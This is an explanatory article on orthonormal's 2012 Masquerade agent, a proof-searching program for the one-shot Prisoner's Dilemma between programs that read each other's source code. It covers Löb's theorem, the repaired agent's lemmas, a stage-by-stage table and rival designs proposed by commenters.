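# Masquerade: orthonormal's 2012 repair of a proof-based agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma

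## What was the agent meant to do, and why did its first version fail?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to Cooperate (C) or Defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs to one player might be as follows, though only their order matters.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

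Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Masquerade is a design for a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against another program, when each can read the other's source code. Patrick LaVictoire, writing as orthonormal, developed it in 2012 on the discussion site LessWrong. He wanted to turn timeless decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of rational choice among agents that can predict one another, into an explicit algorithm. He published a first version in April 2012, reported later that year that it did not work, and then published a repaired version with a proof that it cooperates with itself.

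### Programs that read each other's code

In the opening part of *Decision Theories* (2012), orthonormal imagines a tournament in which programmers submit programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Each program receives its opponent's source code, but it carries no memory from round to round and cannot rewrite itself. X(Y)=C means that program X cooperates when it receives the source code of program Y, and X(Y)=D means that X defects. DefectBot, which always returns D, and CooperateBot, which always returns C, are two very simple entrants that serve as test cases.

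A program can easily achieve mutual cooperation with its exact copies by comparing the opponent's source code with its own, cooperating if the two match and defecting otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and find the idea in earlier papers by Howard and by McAfee. But two CliqueBots that differ only in some coding detail defect against each other. Simulating the opponent to see what it does is no better, because two simulators would simulate each other forever.

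Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, proposed searching for proofs instead in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). His program checks every formal proof up to some enormous length and cooperates if one of them shows that it and its opponent will make the same move. FairBot is a similar program with a simpler rule. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

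As long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program "unexploitable", meaning a program X for which there is no program Y with X(Y)=C and Y(X)=D. It is harder to see what FairBot does against another FairBot, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

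A theorem of mathematical logic settles the matter. Let PA stand for Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. With a suitable numerical code, PA can express statements about programs and about its own proofs. Write □S for the arithmetical statement "PA proves S". Löb's theorem then runs:

> If PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □S → S only when it can also prove S, even though □S → S just means that if PA proves S, then S is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where S is a falsehood such as 0=1. The statement □(0=1) → 0=1 is a way of writing "PA is consistent", so if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves 0=1 and is inconsistent. Löb's theorem makes Masquerade's cooperation possible, but it also caused the first version to fail.

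The cooperation comes from what orthonormal called a Löbian cycle, or circle. If PA proves both □A → B and □B → A, then it proves A and B, by the following steps.

1. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half.
2. Combining this with the two assumptions, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence "A and B", gives a proof of "A and B".

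Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the same statement with the names exchanged. If PA proves A, then FairBot₂ finds that proof and cooperates. So □A → B holds by the definition of FairBot₂, and PA can prove this from the code. The same goes for □B → A. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves both A and B, so both programs cooperate. The same argument does not work for defection, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of cooperation and defects only if it finds none. The two programs do not need identical source code. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and so do FairBots with different proof systems, if the systems share a suitable common core.

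### What orthonormal wanted beyond FairBot

FairBot's one clear defect is that it cooperates with CooperateBot. It quickly finds a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too and gets 2 points when defecting would have earned 3. orthonormal thought this was serious because an opponent that makes the same move whatever it reads turns the game into a one-player problem, and a theory of rational choice should at least get those right.

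*Decision Theories, Part 3.75* (2012), the post with the repaired agent, has the clearest statement of what orthonormal was after. The program should:

- defect against both DefectBot and CooperateBot;
- reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and with itself;
- be unexploitable, in the sense that no opponent can profit by forcing it below the payoff of its default move;
- do all this by a general rule, without special treatment for particular opponents and without recognising its own code.

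That last condition excludes CliqueBot and similar programs. Any algorithm has variants that behave identically although neither variant can prove it, and a program that depends on recognising itself will fail to cooperate with such variants. In the second part of *Decision Theories* (2012), orthonormal also objected to this kind of rule because a patch for one situation gives no guidance about harder ones, such as games with three players. A program that always defects is also unexploitable, as one commenter remarked, but it never gets more than 1 point from FairBot or from its own copy, which is why the list includes cooperation as well as safety.

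### Trying on masks

orthonormal built up the April 2012 agent in stages. At the simplest stage, the agent works out what its opponent would do against CooperateBot and against DefectBot, then imitates whichever does better. This avoids direct self-reference, since the agent reasons about simpler programs in its own place. But it cannot cooperate with a copy of itself. The copy defects against both constant programs, so imitating CooperateBot promises 0 and imitating DefectBot promises 1, and both copies defect.

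To fix this, orthonormal let the agent also imitate conditional programs, which try to predict the opponent's move and answer it by a fixed rule. In a later post, numbered 3.5, orthonormal called the simple programs "masks" and the agent that tries them on "Masquerade". A mask has three settings: an opponent's move to look for, a reply if the mask finds a proof that the opponent makes that move against it, and a reply if it finds none. "Look for C, answer C, otherwise D" is FairBot. If the two replies are the same, the mask is DefectBot or CooperateBot.

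Masquerade then proceeds as follows.

1. For each mask, it tries to deduce what the mask and the opponent do against each other, and notes the mask's payoff.
2. It selects the mask with the highest payoff.
3. It runs a "sanity check", a search for a proof that the opponent will treat Masquerade itself as it treats that mask.
4. If the check succeeds, it makes the move that the mask would make. If not, it makes a safe default move, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is D.

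orthonormal compared each conditional mask to an offer: if I can deduce that you are doing this, I will do that. Masquerade looks for the offer that suits it best among those the opponent would accept, and the sanity check confirms the acceptance. No message passes between the programs, because each gets what it needs from the other's code.

Without the check in step 3, an opponent could exploit Masquerade. orthonormal showed this with an example, in reply to a commenter on the post about the failure who had more or less suggested leaving the check out. Let TrustingBot be Masquerade without step 3, and let its opponent be a program that cooperates with the FairBot mask and with no other. TrustingBot finds that FairBot does best and cooperates, as FairBot would. But its move depends only on how the opponent treats the masks, and the opponent can read that in TrustingBot's code. So the opponent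 defects against TrustingBot itself without losing TrustingBot's cooperation, and scores 3 points to TrustingBot's 0.

With the sanity check in place, two copies of the April agent were supposed to cooperate by the following argument. Each finds that the other cooperates with the FairBot-like mask and that no mask does better than mutual cooperation. Each therefore reaches the sanity check ready to cooperate and looks for a proof that the other cooperates. Two FairBots are in the same position, so the two copies would cooperate through the same Löbian circle.

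Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but a program has to find it, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. A footnote to the April post, for which orthonormal thanked Vladimir Nesov, considers three ways to handle this problem. The first is to use a provability oracle, an idealised device that determines whether a given system proves a given statement, but then the players are no longer algorithms. The second is to find an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof and have the program search at least that far. The third is to search forever, but this leaves the agent helpless in many situations because it never moves when there is no proof to find.

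Searching up to a bound is the realistic choice, and Slepnev was already working on the mathematics. The draft *Loebian cooperation, version 2* (2012) includes a version of Löb's theorem with explicit limits. For a system T that contains PA, there is a computable function L such that, if T proves in at most N symbols that "T proves S in at most L(N) symbols" implies S, then T proves S. Commenters found details to fix, including the number of extra symbols needed to join two proofs. Oracles remove the need to track proof lengths, so most of the later discussion uses provability without limits, but they don't solve the problem that made the agent fail.

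### Where the argument broke down

Over the summer of 2012, orthonormal discussed the design with several people who worked on these questions, and the argument failed when they tried to formalize it. According to orthonormal, Slepnev had sensed the problem immediately. The problem arises even in the easier pairing, Masquerade against FairBot, when both rely on PA.

1. The Löbian circle needs two conditionals. "If PA proves that Masquerade cooperates, FairBot cooperates" follows from FairBot's definition. The other is "if PA proves that FairBot cooperates, Masquerade cooperates".
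2. This other conditional holds only if Masquerade comes to the sanity check with a mask that cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can use the circle only if PA proves that Masquerade selects such a mask.
3. Part of that is easy. PA proves that the CooperateBot and FairBot masks both reach mutual cooperation with FairBot, worth 2.
4. But Masquerade selects the *best* mask. So PA must also prove that no mask scores 3 by defecting while FairBot cooperates.
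5. No mask does, because FairBot never cooperates without a proof, and PA's proofs are sound. To say so inside PA, however, is to say that PA contains no proof of some particular false statement. An inconsistent system proves everything, so "PA does not prove this" already implies "PA is consistent", and PA cannot prove that.

One of the two conditionals is therefore missing. If FairBot has no proof that Masquerade cooperates, it defects. The sanity check then fails, and Masquerade defects as well. An outside observer can see from the two programs that FairBot is safe, but FairBot's own proof system, PA, cannot prove it. If PA proved its own consistency, it would be inconsistent and would also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot.

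The same obstacle had come up in 2010, in the comments under *AI cooperation in practice*. A reader asked about a "Defection Rock", which always defects. The reader argued that Slepnev's program could prove it would defect against the rock, but that it would then have proved that the two make the same move, and so would cooperate. Slepnev answered that the proof of defection assumes the program's proof checker is correct, which people may assume but the program cannot without becoming inconsistent. This limit spared Slepnev's program a paradox, but it is a problem for Masquerade, which needs an opponent to complete the kind of reasoning that the theorem forbids.

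The first version of orthonormal's agent fails because a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, not because of spurious counterfactuals. The opening part of *Decision Theories* illustrates spurious counterfactuals with a program that takes $1 instead of $10 because it has proved "if I take the other option I get nothing", which is true only because the program does not take that option. orthonormal's method avoids such misleading conditionals by reasoning about what the opponent does against other, simpler programs.

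### Why a stronger proof system was not enough

The standard remedy for this limitation of PA is a sequence of stronger systems. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on. Each system can prove that the one below it fails to prove various falsehoods, though it can't prove this about itself. If FairBot has a sufficiently stronger system than Masquerade, or a sufficiently longer limit on its proof search, it can determine which mask Masquerade will select, if necessary by checking every proof that Masquerade could check.

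That only helps the stronger party, and two Masquerades reasoning about each other cannot both be the stronger one. orthonormal tried giving a single agent two oracles, a weak one for searching through the masks and a strong one for the masks themselves and the sanity check. This agent cooperates with FairBot but not with a copy of itself, because each copy's weak oracle would have to show that the other copy cooperates with the FairBot mask, which only the strong oracle can show.

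Some masks cause their own problems. AntiFairBot, for example, looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Suppose it plays FairBot and both use PA. If PA proved that AntiFairBot cooperates, FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. PA could then prove that FairBot cooperates, so AntiFairBot would find that proof and defect, which is a contradiction. If PA proved that FairBot cooperates, FairBot must have found a proof that AntiFairBot cooperates, which leads to the same contradiction. So PA proves neither, and each program makes its default move. FairBot defects and AntiFairBot cooperates, so AntiFairBot gets nothing.

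The conclusion depends on the absence of proofs in PA, so proving it requires a stronger system. A Masquerade that uses the same proof system as FairBot cannot rule out that AntiFairBot scores 3 against FairBot. If Masquerade uses a stronger system for its mask search, FairBot can no longer prove which mask Masquerade will select.

Removing AntiFairBot does not solve the problem, even though no sensible opponent would reward it above both FairBot and DefectBot. orthonormal tried restricting the masks and found that the problem remains in the smallest useful set, which contains only DefectBot and FairBot. PA can easily prove that DefectBot defects, but it cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. To do so, it would have to prove that FairBot's search will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates, which again amounts to proving PA's own consistency. Barasz and colleagues also note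 that PA+1, unlike PA, can prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation.

### FairBotPrime and MasqueradePrime

PA cannot prove that a statement has no proof, but it can prove that a given proof is the first of its kind in some ordering, because that requires checking only the finitely many proofs before it. A program that acts on the first relevant proof it finds is therefore easier to reason about than one that acts only after a search finds nothing. FairBot could be changed to look for proofs that its opponent defects as well as proofs that it cooperates, and to copy whichever move it proves first. Against DefectBot, it would find a proof of defection and stop, and PA could verify every step.

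Unfortunately, such a program may defect against itself. Once a proof of defection also triggers a move, the Löbian circle can lead to defection as well as cooperation, depending on which proof the program finds first. A commenter wondered whether finding either result would make the proof system inconsistent. It would not, because programs that search in different orders are different programs, so the two proofs are about different programs.

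In the comments, orthonormal tried to favor cooperation with two revised agents, FairBotPrime and MasqueradePrime. FairBotPrime first looks only for proofs that its opponent cooperates, and searches long enough to find a Löbian proof of cooperation with a copy of itself. It then looks for proofs of either cooperation or defection, copies the first move it proves, and defects if it proves nothing. MasqueradePrime tries only two masks, DefectBot and FairBotPrime. For each, it uses the first proof it finds of what the mask and the opponent do. If the better of the two results beats mutual defection, it runs the sanity check on that mask. orthonormal noted that MasqueradePrime never has to deduce that a search has failed.

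orthonormal claimed at first that this worked, then tried to prove it lemma by lemma. The match with DefectBot went through: there is a proof of bounded length that MasqueradePrime defects. The match with FairBotPrime did not. One half of the circle was sound, since a proof that FairBotPrime cooperates yields a somewhat longer proof that MasqueradePrime does. In the other direction a proof that MasqueradePrime cooperates was no longer enough, because FairBotPrime acts on whatever it proves first, and someone would also have to show that there is no shorter proof that MasqueradePrime *defects*.

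The head start for cooperation does not cover this case. A proof of what MasqueradePrime will do has to follow its trial of the DefectBot mask against FairBotPrime, and in that trial FairBotPrime spends its entire first period looking only for proofs of cooperation before it can find that DefectBot defects. The resulting proof is longer than that period, so by the time FairBotPrime could reach it, it is also looking for proofs of defection. Ruling out an earlier proof of defection would again require showing, within the proof system, that the system itself can be trusted. orthonormal conceded that the fix failed there unless someone found a cleverer argument that the same system could prove. The repaired agent in Part 3.75 keeps the preference for cooperation but moves up through PA, PA+1 and PA+2 instead of relying on a single long head start.

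## How does the repaired agent work, and is its proof sound?

Unlike the first version, the repaired agent tries on only two masks, DefectBot and a revised FairBot. The revised FairBot no longer has to wait for a search for a proof of cooperation to fail before it defects. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates and then for a proof that its opponent defects, first in PA, then in PA+1, and so on, and copies the first move it can prove.

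Using fewer masks removes pairs such as FairBot and AntiFairBot, whose moves against each other can be proved only in a stronger system than theirs. One commenter thought that CooperateBot should also be a mask, and that adding it would make two Masquerades defect because each would find that it could exploit a cooperator. orthonormal replied that this had the roles reversed. Masquerade works out what it would get by *playing as* CooperateBot, which is 0 because another Masquerade defects against CooperateBot. orthonormal had left CooperateBot out only to avoid needing several easy lemmas.

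The change to FairBot matters more. If the original FairBot searched every system up to PA+4, proving that it defects against DefectBot would require PA+5. The revised FairBot stops searching as soon as it finds a proof in PA that DefectBot defects, so PA+1 is enough to prove that FairBot defects too, however many further systems it could have searched.

A reader asked why the agent climbs through the systems instead of searching the strongest one once, since PA+1 proves everything that PA proves. The climb allows a weaker system to prove which move the agent will make, and the first version failed because its opponents could not prove what it would do. The move itself would be the same with a single search, for a given set of provable statements, because the systems never contradict one another as long as they are consistent.

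### The three programs

N is a fixed number of systems to search, and orthonormal requires it to be greater than 4. With N=5, the systems are PA, PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and PA+4. From here on, "FairBot" means the revised version.

```
FairBot(opponent):
    for each system from PA up to PA+(N-1):
        if the system proves "opponent plays C against FairBot": play C
        if the system proves "opponent plays D against FairBot": play D
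    play D
```

Search works out how a mask fares against the opponent. It gives its answer as a pair, with the mask's move first.

```
Search(opponent, mask):
    for each system from PA up to PA+(N-1):
        for each pair in the order (C,C), (C,D), (D,C), (D,D):
            if the system proves that mask and opponent play this pair:
                answer with the pair
    answer "nothing found"
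```

Masquerade calls Search once for each mask, keeps the pair that pays the mask most, and then runs the sanity check.

```
Masquerade(opponent):
    best = nothing
    for each mask in DefectBot, FairBot:
        if Search(opponent, mask) finds a pair that pays more than best:
            best = that pair
    if best pays more than mutual defection:
        for each system from PA up to PA+(N-1):
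            if the system proves that opponent makes its move
                    in best against Masquerade itself:
                play the mask's move in best
    play D
```

If the proof systems prove only true statements, Masquerade never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it. Its code lets it cooperate only if its best pair begins with C and gives it more than 1 point, and the only such pair is (C,C). Before it cooperates, its sanity check must also find a proof that the opponent cooperates with Masquerade itself.

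### From DefectBot to self-cooperation in eight lemmas

The proof that Masquerade cooperates with itself starts with the simplest matches and moves up one system whenever it has to rule out a contrary proof in the system below.

1. **PA proves that DefectBot defects against everyone.** This follows directly from its code.
2. **PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.** Each copy begins by looking in PA for a proof that the other cooperates. Nothing comes before that search, so PA can prove both halves of the Löbian circle.
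3. **PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.** FairBot first asks whether PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 is the weakest system that can show that the answer is no.
4. **PA+1 proves that Search(DefectBot, DefectBot) gives (D,D).** PA proves the pair (D,D), but Search tries the three other pairs first. PA+1 is needed to show that PA proves none of them.
5. **PA+2 proves that Search gives (D,D) for FairBot and DefectBot, whichever of them is the mask.** By Lemma 3, it takes PA+1 to prove FairBot's move. PA+2 can then show that PA+1 does not also prove one of the pairs that Search tries earlier.
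6. **PA proves that Search(FairBot, FairBot) gives (C,C).** By Lemma 2, PA proves this pair, and it is the first pair that Search tries in the first system, so there is nothing to rule out.
7. **PA+3 proves that Masquerade defects against DefectBot.** By Lemmas 4 and 5, both masks end in mutual defection. Neither pays more than 1 point, so Masquerade skips the sanity check and defects.
8. **PA+3 proves that Masquerade and FairBot cooperate with each other.** By Lemma 5, the DefectBot mask earns 1 point against FairBot, and by Lemma 6 the FairBot mask earns 2. Masquerade therefore reaches the sanity check ready to cooperate, provided that FairBot cooperates with it. This gives one half of a Löbian circle: if PA+3 proves that FairBot cooperates, Masquerade cooperates. The other half is that if PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, FairBot cooperates.

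The theorem is that PA+4 proves Masquerade cooperates with Masquerade. When one copy tries on DefectBot against the other, the result is mutual defection (Lemma 7), and when it tries on FairBot, the result is mutual cooperation (Lemma 8). PA+3 proves both results. Because PA+4 has the axiom that PA+3 is consistent, it can show that Search finds no contrary result first. So PA+4 proves that both copies reach the sanity check ready to cooperate. Each then looks for a proof that the other cooperates, and such a proof exists by the Löbian circle in PA+4.

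### The gap in Lemma 8

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to these discussions, found a gap in the second half of the circle in Lemma 8. Before FairBot looks in PA+3 for a proof that Masquerade cooperates, it has already looked in PA, PA+1 and PA+2 for proofs that Masquerade *defects*. If it had found one, it would have defected and stopped. orthonormal had written that PA+3 can prove there are no such proofs, and Wei Dai asked how. A proof of defection in PA+2, together with a proof of cooperation in PA+3, would make PA+3 inconsistent, but a proof in PA+3 cannot assume that PA+3 is consistent. orthonormal called this a real problem.

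Benja Fallenstein, who later co-wrote the 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, closed the gap with an argument by contradiction that works inside PA+3. Suppose that PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates with FairBot, but that FairBot defects.

1. FairBot must have defected before it reached its search for cooperation in PA+3. So PA, PA+1 or PA+2 proves that Masquerade defects, and since PA+2 includes the weaker systems, PA+2 proves it.
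2. Therefore Masquerade does defect.
3. By the half of the circle that nobody disputed, Masquerade would have cooperated if PA+3 had proved that FairBot cooperates. So PA+3 does not prove that FairBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA+3 is consistent.
4. But PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, by assumption, and also that Masquerade defects, because it proves everything PA+2 proves. So PA+3 is inconsistent, which contradicts step 3.

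The argument never takes the consistency of PA+3 for granted. It derives that consistency from Masquerade's supposed defection, and then contradicts it.

Step 2 needs care because PA+3 has only the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, not that everything PA+2 proves is true, but consistency is enough here. PA+2 can prove that Masquerade reaches the sanity check ready to cooperate, so Masquerade cooperates exactly when the check finds a proof. If the check found one, PA+2 could verify it and so prove that Masquerade cooperates. If PA+2 also proved that Masquerade defects, it would be inconsistent, which PA+3's axiom rules out. orthonormal accepted Fallenstein's argument, and Lemma 8 holds.

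### Would the same reasoning prove defection?

Another commenter argued that the proof of Lemma 8 would also work with "defects" in place of "cooperates". A Löbian circle would then prove that Masquerade and FairBot defect against each other. Since a consistent system cannot prove both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, it could prove neither.

Neither half of the circle for defection holds, because of the order in which the programs search. The first half is that Masquerade defects if PA+3 proves that FairBot defects. But Masquerade reaches the sanity check with cooperation as its tentative move, and it cooperates if any system up to PA+(N−1) proves that FairBot cooperates. To conclude that Masquerade defects, PA+3 would have to prove that no such proof exists in PA+3 or in any stronger system on the list. The other half fails for a similar reason. FairBot looks in PA+3 for a proof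 that Masquerade cooperates before it looks there for a proof of defection, so PA+3 would have to prove that it contains no proof of cooperation. In both cases PA+3 would be proving its own consistency. The circle for cooperation requires PA+3 to rule out contrary proofs only in weaker systems.

Masquerade never searches for what two Masquerades do. It calls Search only on the opponent and a mask, and two copies don't reason about each other directly until the sanity check. This answers another argument by the same commenter, that Masquerade must defect against its own copy because such a search would depend on its own result.

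### Proof lengths

Wei Dai also objected that each proof search must have a length limit, or FairBot might never get to the next line of its code. But the Löbian circle does not automatically work with a limit. The limit might allow proofs of both halves of the circle but be too short for the proof that combines them.

Fallenstein suggested reading each search as a call to a provability oracle. orthonormal said this was the intended meaning and promised to also write up a version with limits, with the limit growing exponentially at each step up the hierarchy. The growth is exponential because a system can prove that a statement has no proof below a certain length by checking every candidate, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length. Fallenstein also thought that every step of the argument would hold with large enough limits, but had not checked this in detail.

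Later work makes this plausible. Barasz and colleagues also prove their results without limits, and say that versions with limits hold for suitable parameters. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs, which implies that two simple FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough. That result is about FairBots, though, and Masquerade needs several levels of search with limits that fit together. The 2012 proof is complete for programs with oracles but is only a sketch for programs that could run.

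### Checking the theorem with a table

Once oracles have replaced length limits, there is a way to check the theorem without following the lemmas. One can work out each program's move in a series of imaginary stages, numbered from 0. At stage n, PA+n and all stronger systems count as inconsistent, so they "prove" everything, while the weaker systems count as consistent. The rule for filling in the table is this:

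At stage n, "PA+i proves S" counts as true if S holds at every stage from i to n−1. If there are no such stages, the statement counts as true automatically.

Each column therefore depends only on the columns to its left. PA+i rules out the stages below i, because its axioms include the consistency of the weaker systems. It proves exactly what holds at all stages from i on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out the general theorems that justify this kind of calculation, most importantly one that Robert Solovay proved in 1976. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a 2026 post about similar programs, compares the method to using a truth table in ordinary logic.

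orthonormal's post has no such table. The one below comes from applying the rule to the three programs above, with N=5 and the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Program and opponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weakest system that proves the final move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D | D | PA+1 |
| Masquerade against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D | D | PA+1 |
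| Masquerade against FairBot | C | D | C | C | C | C | PA+2 |
| FairBot against Masquerade | C | C | D | C | C | C | PA+3 |
| Masquerade against itself | C | D | D | D | C | C | PA+4 |

At stage 0 every statement counts as provable, so each program in the table finds the proof of cooperation that it looks for first, and cooperates. The actions don't change after stage 5, because each program keeps finding the same proofs in the same systems. FairBot cooperates with itself at every stage, and DefectBot always defects.

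When Masquerade plays FairBot, what PA proves at stage 1 depends only on stage 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. So PA "proves" that the DefectBot mask gets 3 points from FairBot, more than the 2 points the FairBot mask gets. The sanity check then tests whether FairBot cooperates with Masquerade. FairBot does so at stage 0, so the check succeeds and Masquerade defects. This is the same apparent chance to exploit FairBot that PA could not rule out in the first version. It is gone by stage 2, because what PA+1 proves there depends on stage 1, where FairBot defects against DefectBot.

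At stage 2, Masquerade's earlier moves against FairBot are C and D. PA has to cover both earlier stages, so it proves neither move. PA+1 covers only stage 1, where Masquerade defects, so FairBot finds a proof of defection and defects. This is the kind of contrary proof Wei Dai worried about, but it appears only at a stage where PA+2 is inconsistent, and PA+3 excludes that stage. At stage 3, PA+1 has to cover both a D and a C, so it proves neither, while PA+2 covers only the C at stage 2. FairBot therefore cooperates at stage 3 and at every later stage.

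When Masquerade plays a copy of itself, PA+1 proves at stage 4 that the DefectBot mask gets mutual defection, worth 1 point. For the FairBot mask, the move pairs at stages 0 to 3, with FairBot's move first, are (C,C), (C,D), (D,C) and (C,C). PA, PA+1 and PA+2 all have to cover stages 2 and 3, where the pairs differ, so they can't prove an outcome. PA+3 covers only stage 3 and proves (C,C), worth 2 points. Masquerade now needs a proof that its copy cooperates. The copy defected at stage 3, so PA, PA+1, PA+2 and PA+3 all fail to prove this. But PA+4 has no earlier stages to cover, so its proof counts as found automatically, and Masquerade cooperates. At stage 5, PA+4 has to cover stage 4, where the copy cooperates, so the check succeeds again, as it does at every later stage.

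With N=4, Masquerade does not search in PA+4, so the sanity check fails at stage 4 and Masquerade defects. The last row stays at D from stage 1 on, and the other four rows do not change. Two Masquerades limited to PA+3 would therefore each cooperate with FairBot but defect against each other, so orthonormal's condition that N be greater than 4 is exactly right.

The table agrees with every lemma it covers, although Lemma 7 assumes more than necessary, since PA+1 already proves that Masquerade defects against DefectBot. The same method also covers the match against CooperateBot, for which orthonormal gave no lemma. Masquerade plays C at stage 0 and D from stage 1 on, because the DefectBot mask earns 3 points and the sanity check confirms that CooperateBot will cooperate. PA+1 therefore proves that Masquerade defects against CooperateBot, as orthonormal wanted.

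## What did the commenters' rival programs show about its limits?

In a second dispute under Part 3.75, commenters accepted the proof and asked whether Masquerade was a good design. One of them, trying to understand it better, came up with a much shorter program that seemed to achieve the same results without masks.

### OpportunisticBot

```
OpportunisticBot(opponent):
    if a short search proves "opponent plays C against OpportunisticBot": play D
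    if a long search proves "opponent plays C against OpportunisticBot": play C
    play D
```

Both of OpportunisticBot's searches use PA, with different limits on proof length. If a short proof shows that the opponent cooperates, as with CooperateBot, that cooperation probably does not depend on what OpportunisticBot does, so OpportunisticBot takes advantage of it by defecting. If only a long proof shows it, the opponent may be cooperating because OpportunisticBot does, so OpportunisticBot cooperates. Against DefectBot, both searches fail and OpportunisticBot defects.

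Two copies cooperate with each other, by the following argument.

1. Suppose there were a short proof that copy 1 cooperates with copy 2. Copy 2 would find it in its first search and defect.
2. But copy 1 cooperates only if its long search proves that copy 2 cooperates, which would now be false. Since PA proves only true statements, there is no such short proof, and the same holds with the copies exchanged.
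3. The long limit is large enough to allow a proof that goes through every possible short proof and confirms this. So the long search can establish that both copies get past their first line.
4. From there, each copy cooperates if its long search proves that the other does, which is a Löbian circle.

Step 3 avoids the problem that made the first Masquerade fail, because PA has only a finite list of proofs to check. The commenter also claimed mutual cooperation with FairBot, which follows from the same argument if FairBot's own search is long enough.

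The commenter also sketched a version for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy, a rule from inputs to actions, without being told which part of the world is its opponent. The program tries the possible payoffs from highest to lowest, checking the policies for each one, until it proves that it follows a policy and gets at least that payoff. With several agents, each needs a proof system strong enough to prove that the others reach the relevant step. The commenter did not know how to arrange this in general.

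A later post, *Yet More Modal Combat*, proposes a similar agent with one weak and one strong proof system. The agent defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with itself and with some FairBots. Like OpportunisticBot, it reasons only about the match it is playing.

### Slow opponents

The commenter asked for a problem that Masquerade solves and OpportunisticBot does not. orthonormal offered SlowCooperateBot, which searches PA+1 for a proof that 2+2=3, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates in practice, but proving this requires proving that its search fails. If OpportunisticBot's short search misses the proof that SlowCooperateBot cooperates and its long search finds it, OpportunisticBot cooperates and gets 2 points when defecting would have earned 3. Masquerade defects however long SlowCooperateBot's search is, because it either proves that the DefectBot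 mask earns 3 or proves nothing about either mask and defects by default.

The commenter thought the comparison unfair, because Masquerade searched up to PA+4 and OpportunisticBot had only two, lower levels. Raising those levels to a third and a fourth would not help by itself, since a longer delay would recreate the problem. But the commenter believed there would then also be an opponent, SlowFairBot, that Masquerade handled worse than the stronger OpportunisticBot did. SlowFairBot searches at the third level for a proof that 2+2=3, then at the fourth for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and it cooperates if it finds the second proof. According to the commenter, the stronger OpportunisticBot cooperates with SlowFairBot, while a Masquerade with N=4 wrongly defects. The commenter considered the two agents even, but suspected that slow opponents distracted from Masquerade's real point.

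orthonormal replied that after such a delay Masquerade basically has to start from scratch, and needs a few more levels before it can cooperate. It would still work, he thought, if SlowFairBot delayed up to PA+3 but searched for cooperation in PA+7. In an edit he conceded that Masquerade as written would end in mutual defection. He suggested limiting the mask search to a lower level than SlowFairBot's search and the sanity check, instead of using the same N for everything.

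This remedy is plausible if the levels are limits on proof length, because SlowFairBot's longer search can then check every proof available to the mask search and establish which mask Masquerade selects. It does not work if the levels are the systems PA, PA+1 and so on. The stage-by-stage method used for the table above shows this for a SlowFairBot that delays up to PA+3 and searches PA+7. From stage 4 to stage 7 its search succeeds automatically, so it cooperates even with DefectBot. At stage 7, a mask search that reaches PA+4 therefore finds that the DefectBot mask earns 3, and one that stops earlier finds nothing. Masquerade defects in both cases. From stage 8 on, SlowFairBot's search has to cover stage 7, where Masquerade defects, so the search fails and SlowFairBot defects too. Length limits and hierarchies of oracles therefore differ in an interesting way here, contrary to Paul Christiano's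 view, which orthonormal had quoted.

TemptingCooperateBot was an attempt to trick Masquerade into cooperating with a program it could exploit. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it searches PA+4 for a proof that 2+2=3, and cooperates if it finds none. Its mutual cooperation with FairBot is easy to prove, but proving that it cooperates with DefectBot requires PA+5. A Masquerade that stopped at PA+4 would find only the 2-point payoff for the FairBot mask.

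orthonormal answered that Masquerade correctly defects, because PA+5 proves that the DefectBot mask earns 3. He had always imagined a large N, and PA+4 had no special importance. In fact Masquerade defects even if it stops at PA+4. It does choose the FairBot mask, but PA cannot prove that Masquerade will cooperate, so proving that TemptingCooperateBot cooperates with Masquerade also takes PA+5. The sanity check fails, and Masquerade's default move earns it 3 points.

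orthonormal was willing to accept that a program sometimes runs out of time before it can find mutual cooperation. What he disliked in OpportunisticBot was that it sometimes "regrets it has too much power": against SlowCooperateBot, it would have scored more if it had stopped searching sooner.

### Regret as a test of optimality

orthonormal then tried to turn this idea of regret into a general standard. He had compared his position to having a universal Turing machine without the Church–Turing thesis, meaning that he had a working program but no good statement of the general problem it solved.

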